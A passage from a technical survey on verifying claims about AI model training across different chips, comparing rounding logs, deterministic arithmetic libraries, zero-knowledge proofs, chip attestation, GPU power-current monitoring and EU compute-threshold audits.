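The low checking rate works only if providers fear the penalty. A single false interval has a 5 percent chance of being replayed, so the provider must put down a deposit, about $490 in this example, which it loses if a check fails. This may deter a company seeking a profit on a small job, but it would not deter a government that wanted to hide a military model.

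Liu and Sharma avoid differences between chips by repeating steps on the trainer's own accelerators during training. Their software compresses the weights into a fingerprint after every step, using projections similar to those in Activation-DiFR, and repeats a random 1 percent of the steps. If 300 steps are false, the chance of repeating at least one of them is 95 percent. For models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the scheme lengthened training by at most 19 percent when the work was split between two GPUs.

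The outside verifier receives a signed record of these checks and does not need the same chips as the trainer. But the checking software runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the software's code and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its secrets. A rival government would have good reason to doubt this, since the trainer controls the machines and could have months to study the software.

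## Schemes that make recomputation exact

An exact comparison catches the small false changes that a tolerance lets through, but it only works if an honest verifier can get the same bits on different hardware. Researchers have tried several ways to make this possible. The prover can record how it rounded, so that the verifier can round the same way. Both parties can use software that does the same arithmetic on every chip. The prover can also keep its usual kernels and record enough about them for the verifier to repeat the calculation on the same type of chip or an emulation of it.

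### Recording how the prover rounded

Rounding differences between GPUs start in the lowest bits of a number. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have both parties compute each layer in FP64 and round the result to FP32, which removes most of the differences. A few remain because the two results fall on opposite sides of the halfway point between two FP32 numbers and round in opposite directions, and one such difference is enough to make the runs diverge.

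Their example uses smaller formats. Suppose two GPUs add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in FP32, then round the sum to FP16. The prover's GPU adds 0.2 last and gets about 23.3828144. The verifier's GPU adds 0.2 to 10.02 first and gets 23.3828125, which is exactly halfway between the neighbouring FP16 values, 23.375 and 23.390625. The prover's sum is just above that halfway point and rounds up to 23.390625, while the verifier's is a tie and rounds to 23.375.

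To prevent the mismatch, the prover writes "up" in a log. The verifier, which has rounded down, reads the entry and moves up to the next FP16 value, 23.390625. Both parties then continue with the same number.

If the verifier copied every rounding direction the prover logged, it would create new errors. Suppose the prover gets 23.390624 and the verifier gets 23.390626. Both round to 23.390625, the prover by rounding up and the verifier by rounding down. If the prover logged "up", the verifier would round up to 23.40625 instead. The prover therefore logs "ignore" whenever its result is within a set threshold of the number it rounds to.

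Srivastava and colleagues set a threshold for each type of operation by comparing outputs on different GPUs. The threshold was 0.305 of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers for a convolution, 0.465 for a linear layer and 0.499 for normalization. A value is never more than half a gap from the nearest FP32 number, so if values are evenly spread, the prover records a direction for about 39 percent of outputs from convolutions, 7 percent from linear layers and 0.2 percent from normalization.

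"Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism" tests its scheme on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. The tests covered ResNet-50 (23 million weights), trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 (117 million weights), fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Every pair of runs ended with identical weights when the verifier used the trainer's log of rounding decisions, but rounding without the log did not achieve this. The verifier needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, out of many millions of logged values.

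Each step took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The paper describes the baseline only as training without rounding or disk writes, so these ratios may leave out the slowdown from switching to FP64. After compression, the log took up to 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. Saving GPT-2's weights at every step would have taken 2.78 GB.

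Storage would still be a serious problem for a large run, because the log grows with the amount of data. The GPT-2 batches held 512 tokens, so the log took about 39 KB per token. At that rate, a run on 400 billion tokens would produce a log of about 16 petabytes, and a model with more or wider layers would produce a larger one. A prover whose runs repeat exactly on its own GPUs could perhaps regenerate the log for only the segments a verifier selects. Srivastava and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test training split across several GPUs.

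The log also gives a dishonest prover some influence over the verifier's arithmetic. Under the published rule, the verifier follows an "up" whenever its result is above the number it would round to, even if that result is far from the halfway point. A prover could use this to shift many values by one unit in the last place. The verifier can mostly prevent this by refusing to correct values whose distance from the halfway point is greater than the largest difference between honest GPUs.

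Even then, a prover who knows the verifier's GPU can choose the rounding direction for the few values that really are close to a rounding boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every possible outcome still comes from the agreed data and settings. In their tests, the weights of models trained on different GPUs differed by a distance of about 1.1, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in a different order. The argument is plausible, but they leave a full analysis of manipulated logs to future work.

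### Finding the first step in dispute

Once honest runs match exactly, two parties who disagree can find out where their runs first differed. In the procedure of Srivastava and colleagues, a client who suspects the prover asks a verifier to repeat the whole training run. Both parties build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. The search then works as follows:

1. The parties compare the hashes at the top of their trees. If these match, every checkpoint matches and the dispute is over.
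2. If they differ, the prover reveals the two hashes that were combined to make its top one. The verifier follows the earlier half of the run if its hash differs from the verifier's own, and otherwise follows the later half.
3. They repeat this until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. They agree on the one before it.
4. A judge repeats the training between those two checkpoints and sees whose hash is wrong.

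With 100,000 checkpoints, this takes 17 rounds. A prover who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. One honest verifier can expose a false run but has to repeat all the training, so the procedure is better suited to investigating a specific suspicion than to routine checks. The judge cannot tell from a wrong hash whether the party that produced it cheated or had a faulty chip.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, continue the search down to a single operation. They work mainly at Gensyn, which develops ways to train models on other people's computers. In their scheme, a client pays two or more providers to do the same job, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. The referee will accept the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but it can accept a false one if all of them are dishonest.

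The providers first narrow the dispute to one training step. They might each send 20 checkpoint hashes, rerun the first interval on which they disagree, and divide that interval into 20 again. In total, they rerun 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on, or about 5.3 percent of the training.

They then list every operation in the disputed step, including the backward pass and the optimizer. Each entry names the operation and gives hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs between the lists and checks what differs:

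- **The operation or its connections:** The referee compares both versions with the model that the client specified.
- **An input:** The referee traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation, on which both providers agree.
- **An output:** The referee runs that one operation itself.

The referee does none of the model's arithmetic unless an output is disputed. Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The hash of each checkpoint covers the whole list of operations, so a provider cannot rewrite the list after learning which step is in dispute.

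### One order of operations on every chip

This procedure would find an honest provider at fault if its GPU rounded differently from the referee's machine. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operations with a fixed order of addition. Microsoft's RepDL library had used the same idea earlier. In a RepOps matrix multiplication, the GPU can compute the entries of the result in parallel and in any order, but it always adds the products that make up each entry one at a time, in the same sequence.

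RepOps originally supported only FP32, because NVIDIA GPUs generally follow the IEEE 754 standard in that format. Arun and colleagues timed it on the T4, the RTX 3090 and two versions of the A100. On an A100, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67 percent longer with RepOps than with ordinary PyTorch, and on a T4 it took 374 percent longer. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126 percent longer on the larger A100.

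The comparison runs also used FP32, so the slowdown would be greater against the BF16 training that most developers use. These experiments measured speed, and the paper cites a separate demonstration with Llama models on a CPU and a GPU as evidence that the bits match. This version worked only when the whole model ran on one GPU.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn later extended RepOps to a full training run. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Most of the model's matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. Since integer sums don't depend on the order of addition, RepOps can use the GPU's fast tensor cores for these multiplications.

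The other operations have to use conventions that every supported chip can follow. Apple GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, so RepOps makes NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors do the same. Division by a whole number also varies, because NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal instead of dividing. RepOps multiplies by the same precomputed reciprocal on every chip.

Donaghy and colleagues also had to replace part of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, because its order of addition depends on the cluster. When they repeated one of its sums on a single device, the result matched to within about one part in 10¹¹ but was not bit-for-bit identical. In their replacement, the GPUs in each machine exchange their numbers, then add them in a fixed order. The machines then add their totals in pairs, then in pairs of pairs. A verifier with one chip can work through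 the 48 GPUs' shares in turn and combine them in the same order. The new sum between machines took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's with two machines and 3.54 times as long with six.

Training was 6.8 times slower than ordinary BF16 training on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. Hashing the training state took another 6 seconds of each 28-second step. The model's loss also ended about 0.2 higher than that of a BF16 version trained with the same recipe. A company with a \$100 million training run is unlikely to accept such a slowdown and increase in loss voluntarily.

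Judging by the speed of one eight-GPU machine, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. They publish a hash for every step but a checkpoint only for every hundredth, so a volunteer could need about 25 hours to check a step just before the next checkpoint. They used the hashes to check repeated steps when they restarted their own run, but they report no results from audits on other kinds of hardware.

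### Sums that are exact in any order

With low-precision floating-point formats, chips from different makers round differently inside a single instruction, so fixing the order of addition isn't enough to make recomputation exact. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by ensuring that nothing needs rounding until the end of each sum. It uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale.

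Before scaling, every MXFP4 number is a multiple of 0.5 between −6 and 6. The product of two such numbers is a multiple of 0.25 and is at most 36 in size, so it equals a whole number of quarters, up to 144. The sum of 4,096 products is then at most

$$4096 \times 144 = 589{,}824$$

quarters. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If all the blocks have the same scale, no partial sum needs rounding, so neither the order of addition nor the chip's rounding rule can affect the result.

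In practice, the scales vary, which uses up some of this spare room. Rhyner and colleagues found that, in one training run, 24 bits were still enough for exact addition in any order for 99.2 percent of matrix outputs. By comparison, adding arbitrary double-precision numbers exactly requires 2,098 bits, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*.

CertiSum uses an upper bound that takes little compute to identify results that are certain to be exact, then recalculates the rest with a slower exact method. For attention and most weight gradients, it uses the exact method from the start because the check would often fail. It also keeps the same 32 numbers in each block however the GPUs divide the work, and it does not round partial sums before the GPUs combine them.

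Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, and the weights and optimizer states matched bit for bit. With the makers' usual MXFP4 software, the losses on the two chips differed from the first step onward, by as much as 13 percent on web text and 20 percent on code. On the AMD GPUs, they changed the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 steps, and the results still matched those from a single GPU.

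Training steps with CertiSum were 12 to 61 percent slower than inexact MXFP4 steps on larger inputs, and up to 77 percent slower on smaller ones. On the larger inputs, CertiSum was at least as fast as BF16 training. These timings come only from AMD GPUs, and no experiment used more than four GPUs. In the test across makers, the GPUs never had to combine partial sums with one another. The method depends on numbers with very few digits, and Rhyner and colleagues expect it to need the slow calculation more often in 8-bit formats. It will therefore be most useful if developers adopt 4-bit training.

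### Replaying ordinary kernels on the same type of chip

The prover has much less to change if the verifier uses the same type of chip. *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a service that answers prompts. Every request specifies one GPU type and the software versions, and anyone who checks the answer must use the same GPU type. Operators put down a deposit, which they lose if a committee of verifiers repeats the request and gets different bytes.

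In tests on two machines with H100s, all 10,000 runs matched, but none of the comparisons between an A100 and an H100 did. The custom matrix kernels ran at 95 to 98 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. Some early mismatches came from faulty memory and stopped once the team turned on error correction. The paper attributes the differences between GPU generations mainly to software scheduling, but bench tests have since shown that the A100 and H100 also add numbers differently in hardware.

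This rule would be harder to apply in an international agreement, because a verifier would have to obtain every type of chip the other side uses, including any the other side designs and makes itself.

For training, the prover also has to remove the run-to-run variation in the backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured how much this slows training for a Llama model with 7 billion weights, split among eight H100s in one machine. Deterministic settings made each step 1.6 percent slower with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192. Most of the extra time went to the backward pass of attention. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported slowdown of 2 percent for Megatron Core, a widely used training library.

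Deterministic attention is slow because the GPU's compute units must wait for one another before adding to the same gradient. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic backward pass in FlashAttention-3 can lose up to 37.9 percent of its throughput. Changing the order of the work reduced the waiting and made this pass up to 1.28 times as fast on NVIDIA H800s. If the largest gain applied to the worst case, the loss would fall to about 20 percent. DeepSeek-V4 instead keeps the order fixed by giving each compute unit a separate buffer.

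Making communication deterministic could slow training more. In tensor parallelism, GPUs split each matrix multiplication and add their partial results in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that NVIDIA's fast method, which uses the switch inside the machine to add the numbers, was not deterministic for messages above 128 MB. The two deterministic alternatives reduced bandwidth by 64 and 89 percent.

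They estimate that the faster alternative could add 6 to 10 percent to the step time, but argue that the effect may be small because the GPUs can calculate while data is moving. Their example uses a 100 MB message, which is below the size at which they saw the problem, so it does not settle the question. They propose a custom kernel for these sums but have not built it.

The other kinds of communication tested inside the machine were deterministic at almost full speed. Sums between machines were deterministic too, but the test used only two machines. Adding two numbers gives the same result in either order, so a test with more machines would be more informative.

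### What emulation still lacks

With the same chips and software, a verifier can replay the backward pass without knowing how each kernel works. Companies already do this internally, as ByteDance does with OpGuard. But an outside verifier would also need the same number of GPUs with the same connections, or software that adds numbers in the same order on fewer GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues built such software for their own communication system, not for NCCL.

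Emulation is further from covering a whole training step, since the emulators of Badash and colleagues and Cankaya cover only matrix multiplication and the forward pass. A full emulator would also need the backward pass of attention, the kernels that sum weight gradients, the optimizer, and NCCL's order of addition for each cluster layout. If a network switch does the adding, someone would also have to work out how the switch rounds, which the published chip models do not cover.

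Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues specify a record that would help make recomputation exact. It includes the order of addition, the chosen matrix and attention kernels, and the order in which GPUs combine their results. They consider it an open problem to generate such a record automatically from a developer's training code.

Rounding logs, RepOps and CertiSum all require the prover to change its arithmetic before training starts, so they cannot verify models that already exist. Replay and emulation could work for an existing model, but only if its developer used deterministic kernels and kept the necessary records.

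| Route | Burden on the prover | Burden on the verifier | Chips covered | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | higher precision; 1.2–1.4 times the step time; up to 96 MB of logs per step | higher precision; 1.3–1.7 times the step time | three types of NVIDIA GPU | 117 million weights, fine-tuning |
| Fixed order in FP32 (Arun and colleagues) | 67–374% more time for a model with a billion weights | the same slowdown for a full re-run; one operation for a referee | four NVIDIA GPUs timed | 8 billion weights, fine-tuning, timed only |
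| Fixed order with 8-bit integers (Donaghy and colleagues) | 5.2–6.8 times the training time, plus hashing | about 15 minutes per step on one H100 | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 1.6 billion weights, full pre-training |
| Exact 4-bit sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | 12–77% more time than inexact 4-bit training | the same software on a supported GPU | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | 8 billion weights, 200 steps |
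| Replay on the same chip type | deterministic kernels and full records; 1.6–8.2% more time in one test | the same chips, software and division of work | one type at a time | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues); companies replay larger runs internally |
| Emulation | deterministic kernels and full records | very slow, so suitable only for small samples | several types of NVIDIA GPU | 4 billion weights, forward pass only (Cankaya) |

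## Cryptographic proofs, attested chips and physical measurement

To repeat a training segment, a verifier needs suitable chips and access to the developer's weights and data, which the developer may refuse to share. Instead, the developer can supply a mathematical proof of the result, the chips can sign a statement about the software they ran, or the verifier can measure the current the chips draw. These methods do not require the verifier to match another machine's rounding, but differences between chips still cause other problems.

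### What a zero-knowledge proof covers

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could publish a commitment to its secret weights and later prove that those weights gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. The verifier would not see the weights or run the model.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B. The verifier can pick a column of random numbers r and test whether

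$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Computing the full product of two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. ByteDance's AEGIS uses a similar test, with ones in place of the random numbers, to find faulty chips. A proof system applies such tests to a whole calculation while keeping the numbers hidden.

The tests need exact arithmetic, so most proof systems work in a finite field, where whole numbers wrap around at a large prime as hours do on a clock. The order of addition does not affect the result there. A GPU adds the terms on the two sides of the equation in different orders and rounds the sums differently, so an honestly computed product can fail the tests.

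The usual solution is to convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of some small unit, and prove that calculation instead. The proof therefore covers a substitute for the calculation the GPU ran. In the earlier FP16 example, it would prove the exact sum, 1, even if the GPU had returned 0.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap acceptable for inference but not for training. During inference, it mostly matters when two tokens are nearly tied, and a provider could avoid the problem even then by sending the customer the stand-in's answer. For training, the claim is that a particular sequence of GPU operations produced the weights, and the stand-in's weights would already differ slightly from the saved ones after one step.

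A developer could narrow the gap by training mostly in integers, as Gensyn did with Open-1B at a large cost in speed.

The largest training step proved in the June 2026 survey by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues was done with VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step of fine-tuning on OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights. The fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so this was much less than a full training step. Proving 1,000 of these steps one after another would take almost three days. The proof is also for fixed-point arithmetic rather than the GPU's own arithmetic.

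### A design for proving the GPU's own arithmetic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would prove the BF16 and FP32 operations the GPU performed. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the initial weights, the dataset and a specification of every operation in a training step. The specification itself stays private.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the specification.
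3. During training, the developer's software hashes six arrays in every layer at every step. Devices on the network hash the data that passes between machines.
4. Once these hashes are fixed, the verifier picks a step and some random entries in its arrays. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs to recover the values.
5. The developer proves that the values match the hashes and that each chosen entry follows from its inputs under the GPU's rounding rules.

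The network devices provide evidence that does not come from the developer. Without them, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a calculation that it never used in training.

In this design, the developer does the recomputation instead of the verifier, so the developer still needs deterministic kernels and must be able to return to any step the verifier picks. For a model with 405 billion weights, saving the BF16 weights takes 81 TB for 100 steps and would take about 405 petabytes for all 500,000 steps of a long run. The developer could instead replay from occasional checkpoints, but would then have to keep the same type of chip and the same software available for as long as the verifier may ask questions.

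To prove floating-point arithmetic inside a finite field, the system splits each number into its sign, exponent and mantissa, all whole numbers. It uses simple equations, called constraints, to enforce the rounding rules. Each multiply-and-add step needs about 90 constraints. Checking every entry in one of the larger matrix products would need about 50 trillion constraints, so the system checks 4,605 random entries per product.

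If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^{4605}$$

A check of randomly sampled entries is practically certain to find an error when 1 percent of the entries are wrong, but has only a 37 percent chance when 0.01 percent are. If only one entry in an array of 34 million is wrong, the chance of finding it is about 1 in 7,300. An exact comparison of the whole array would always find it.

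The proposed rounding rules also do not match the chips' arithmetic. The main circuit adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest value after each addition, while an H100 adds products in groups of sixteen and drops the extra bits. So an honest developer using H100 tensor cores would often fail the check as specified.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that each type of GPU has its own order of addition and rounding, and that each needs a hand-built circuit for now. The published chip models could supply the rules for NVIDIA and AMD circuits, but not for other makers' accelerators. So a verifier who uses proofs does not need to own the developer's chips, but someone still has to find out exactly how those chips round.

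### Measurements, estimates and missing parts

Nobody has built a complete system for zero-knowledge verification of frontier training, which the paper's title says "is possible". The measurements cover only the changes to training, and the figures for the proofs are estimates.

| Part of the design | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels | 1.6–8.2% more time per step | measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
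| Reading the arrays from memory for hashing | 0.2% more time | measured |
| Processing them with an unoptimised kernel | 1.6–3.3% more time | measured |
| Hashing them with an optimised kernel | 0.5–1.5% more time | estimated |
| All changes to training, for 405 billion weights | about 2–10% of the training cost | estimated |
| One multiplication and addition in the proof | 50–150 constraints | estimated |
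| Proof of one complete step, for 405 billion weights | about 26 trillion constraints | estimated |
| Time until a usable proof of concept | about 36 months | estimated |

The total for training uses the determinism overhead from the test on a 7-billion-weight model, although the model being trained is almost 60 times as large. The total also excludes the overhead of making tensor parallelism deterministic.

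These estimates imply that a verifier could request proofs of only a few complete steps. At the assumed rate of a million constraints per second on each GPU, proving one complete step would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, or seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. That is about 0.07 percent of a 10-million-GPU-hour training run. Proving ten steps would take 0.7 percent as much computation as the run, and if 1 percent of the steps were false, the ten would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a false one. The verifier could check more steps by requesting proofs for only one or two arrays in each.

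The biggest technical gap is the backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. They set a first target of a million weights and say they would have to redesign the protocol if this proved impossible.

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. It leaves out mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres, all of which are common in current frontier development. The network devices also cannot monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine. The software does not send data between machines in a stable, documented format, so the verifier cannot yet match that traffic to the arrays in the training record.

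Silent data corruption would be a problem too, because a developer cannot prove that a faulty result followed the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of about 10 million GPU-hours. The rates of detected incidents at Meta and ByteDance imply only three to five in a run of that size. For their higher estimate, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies of ordinary data-centre processors, so it may not apply to GPUs.

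### FlashProve and proofs of inference

Proofs of inference are much closer to practical use. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced a faster prototype called FlashProve. The provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each answer, to show customers that nobody has substituted another model or tampered with the output.

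The FlashProve tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 with 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

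On average, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model with vLLM in FP8 on eight H100s. At the heaviest load, it took 94 times as much. This compares only speed, so it does not show that the proved arithmetic gives the same bits as vLLM's FP8 kernels.

A 72-fold overhead is too high to prove every answer a large service sends, but it is practical for an audit. If a developer wanted to prove its answers to the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, and each question and its answer together came to 1,024 tokens, one H100 could generate the proofs in about 3.4 hours. The proofs would take up 25 GB, and the verifier could check them in about six hours without a GPU. The check uses exact arithmetic, so the result does not depend on which computer the verifier uses.

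The software still needs independent review. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that a slow reference verifier accepts only statements covered by its security theorem. Most users would run a faster verifier written in C++, which agreed with the reference on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally checked. A bug in that program should not make a sound verifier accept a false proof, but it could reveal secret information.

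FlashProve cannot prove training because it relies on the weights staying fixed. Committing to them takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment then covers about 16 million requests. Training changes the weights at every step, so committing to them for 500,000 steps would alone take about 37 years on the same equipment. More machines or a different kind of commitment could shorten this, but FlashProve also does not cover the backward pass or the optimizer.

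### Chips that sign what they run

Some processors and AI accelerators can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. The hardware hashes the software and signs the hash with a secret key. An auditor can then compare the signed hash with one published for the program's source code (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). Public logs of these signatures let the auditor check later what was running on a given day.

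An attestation identifies the program but does not by itself identify the data or show that the program's output is correct. To support a claim about training, the attested program would also have to hash its training data, settings and saved checkpoints. Liu and Sharma's checking software currently relies on obfuscated code to stop the trainer from tampering with it, but it could in principle run in this kind of protected environment.

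Rounding cannot cause a false alarm here because the verifier does not compare numerical results. The attestation could also supply part of the record needed for an exact replay, such as the chip model and software versions. But a chip with silent data corruption can run the right program, sign the right hash and still return a wrong number.

The verifier has to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, and the way they protect the secret keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that these systems usually give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. NVIDIA lists such attacks as out of scope for the H100's protected mode, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This is a serious weakness when the party under inspection owns the data centre and has unlimited access to the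 chips.

The workshop summary also says current systems are typically unsuitable for large-scale training. Purpose-built verification chips could do better, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing and deploying them would take six to ten years.

In a cluster with chips from several makers, the verifier has to check signatures from each maker and trust all the makers. noze describes a Google service that attests AMD processors and a TPU platform together, so combining signatures is feasible in at least one case. In training, however, one untrustworthy chip can undermine the whole claim, because the gradients from all the chips are added together. If network cards or switches do some of the adding, the verifier has to trust them too.

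Chips from different makers can produce different numerical results even when each maker provides signatures, so the record has to show which chip did each part of the work in case the verifier later wants to replay a segment.

### Measuring a GPU's current

A verifier can learn something about a GPU's work, without trusting the GPU's software or maker, by measuring the current it draws. The current changes with the calculation being performed, and a sensor around the power cable can record those changes. The verifier needs physical access to install the sensor but does not need to see the weights or data.

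For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings on one NVIDIA H200, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tests whether a GPU is doing only the work its operator declared. The verifier first records the GPU's supply current during the declared work, then looks for anything different, so building the detector requires no examples of prohibited work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was inference and idling, and training was prohibited.

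The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained training, including training that the operator had tried to disguise. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 periods of hidden training in the test, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Kimpson's count of detections includes 47 periods that began when an alarm was already on.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU ran inference for only about 29 minutes of that time and was idle for the rest. No false alarm occurred during inference, but 29 minutes is too short a test to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 per hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean more than 1,100 per hour in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. A verifier would need a much lower rate or a good way to combine signals from many of them.

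The results depend on a reference recording that contains all the declared work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of idle time, so a verifier would notice that mistake quickly.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. One part of the reference is used to fit the detector and the other to set its alarm threshold. When idling appeared only in the second part, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 periods of hidden training and raised no false alarms. A reference that contains prohibited work can cause the same kind of silent failure. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and then test the detector on known examples of prohibited work. Kimpson also recommends recording over several days, because in a rough test a detector using a reference from one session flagged 29 percent of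 the same kind of inference on other days.

Recording the reference on the monitored GPU avoids transferring it between chips, but the verifier needs access to every GPU it monitors. Classifiers trained elsewhere can be unreliable even on the same type of GPU. When Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to the new recordings, one labelled all the declared prompt processing as training and the other only 2.4 percent. Neither study measured current on another type of accelerator. Kimpson cites a study that reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU, but that study used readings from the chips' own monitoring software, which the operator controls.

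An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Non-AI work and a training run that discarded every update to the model both set it off almost continuously. Measuring the current therefore cannot confirm which data or learning rate a developer used, or whether a run produced a particular set of weights.

Measuring a GPU's electrical current could still help to reveal training that the developer left out of the record, which recomputation cannot do. If the developer recorded the GPU as idle or answering prompts, but the current does not match, the verifier has a reason to ask what else was running.

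## Audits of developers and their computing records

The EU's main legal test for large AI models uses the total amount of computing that went into a model. The developer calculates and reports this total, so the test requires no replay of training or sensor on a power cable. Rounding has almost no effect on the total, because an A100 and an H100 that train the same model on the same data carry out the same additions and multiplications, even if the results differ in their last digits. Mixed hardware can still change the reported figure, because there is more than one reasonable way to add up the work of different chips.

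### The EU threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30 percent of its reported estimate, as long as it documents its assumptions. A developer could therefore report 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations when the true number is at the threshold, and still be within the permitted error.

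The total includes computation outside the main training run. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the work of generating all 100. Generation can account for most of the total. In a typical dense model, generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token it trains on therefore takes about 20 operations per weight for generation and 6 for training. A developer who left out the discarded samples would report 8 operations per weight instead of 26.

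Developers can leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, training reward models, and training a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. They can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer near the threshold could perhaps lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

When a developer merges existing models, it has to include the computing that went into each one, and another company may hold the records of that computing. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that current systems for signing software records cannot represent a model with several parents.

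Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later and has opened a channel for whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

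In a November open letter, several civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test scores (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests three ways to check developers' declarations of training compute: comparing two methods of counting, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing two counts can expose a mistake in a declared total, but it can't reveal a training run that the developer never declared. Protecting whistleblowers and monitoring clusters would help find undeclared runs.

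### One run on two types of chip

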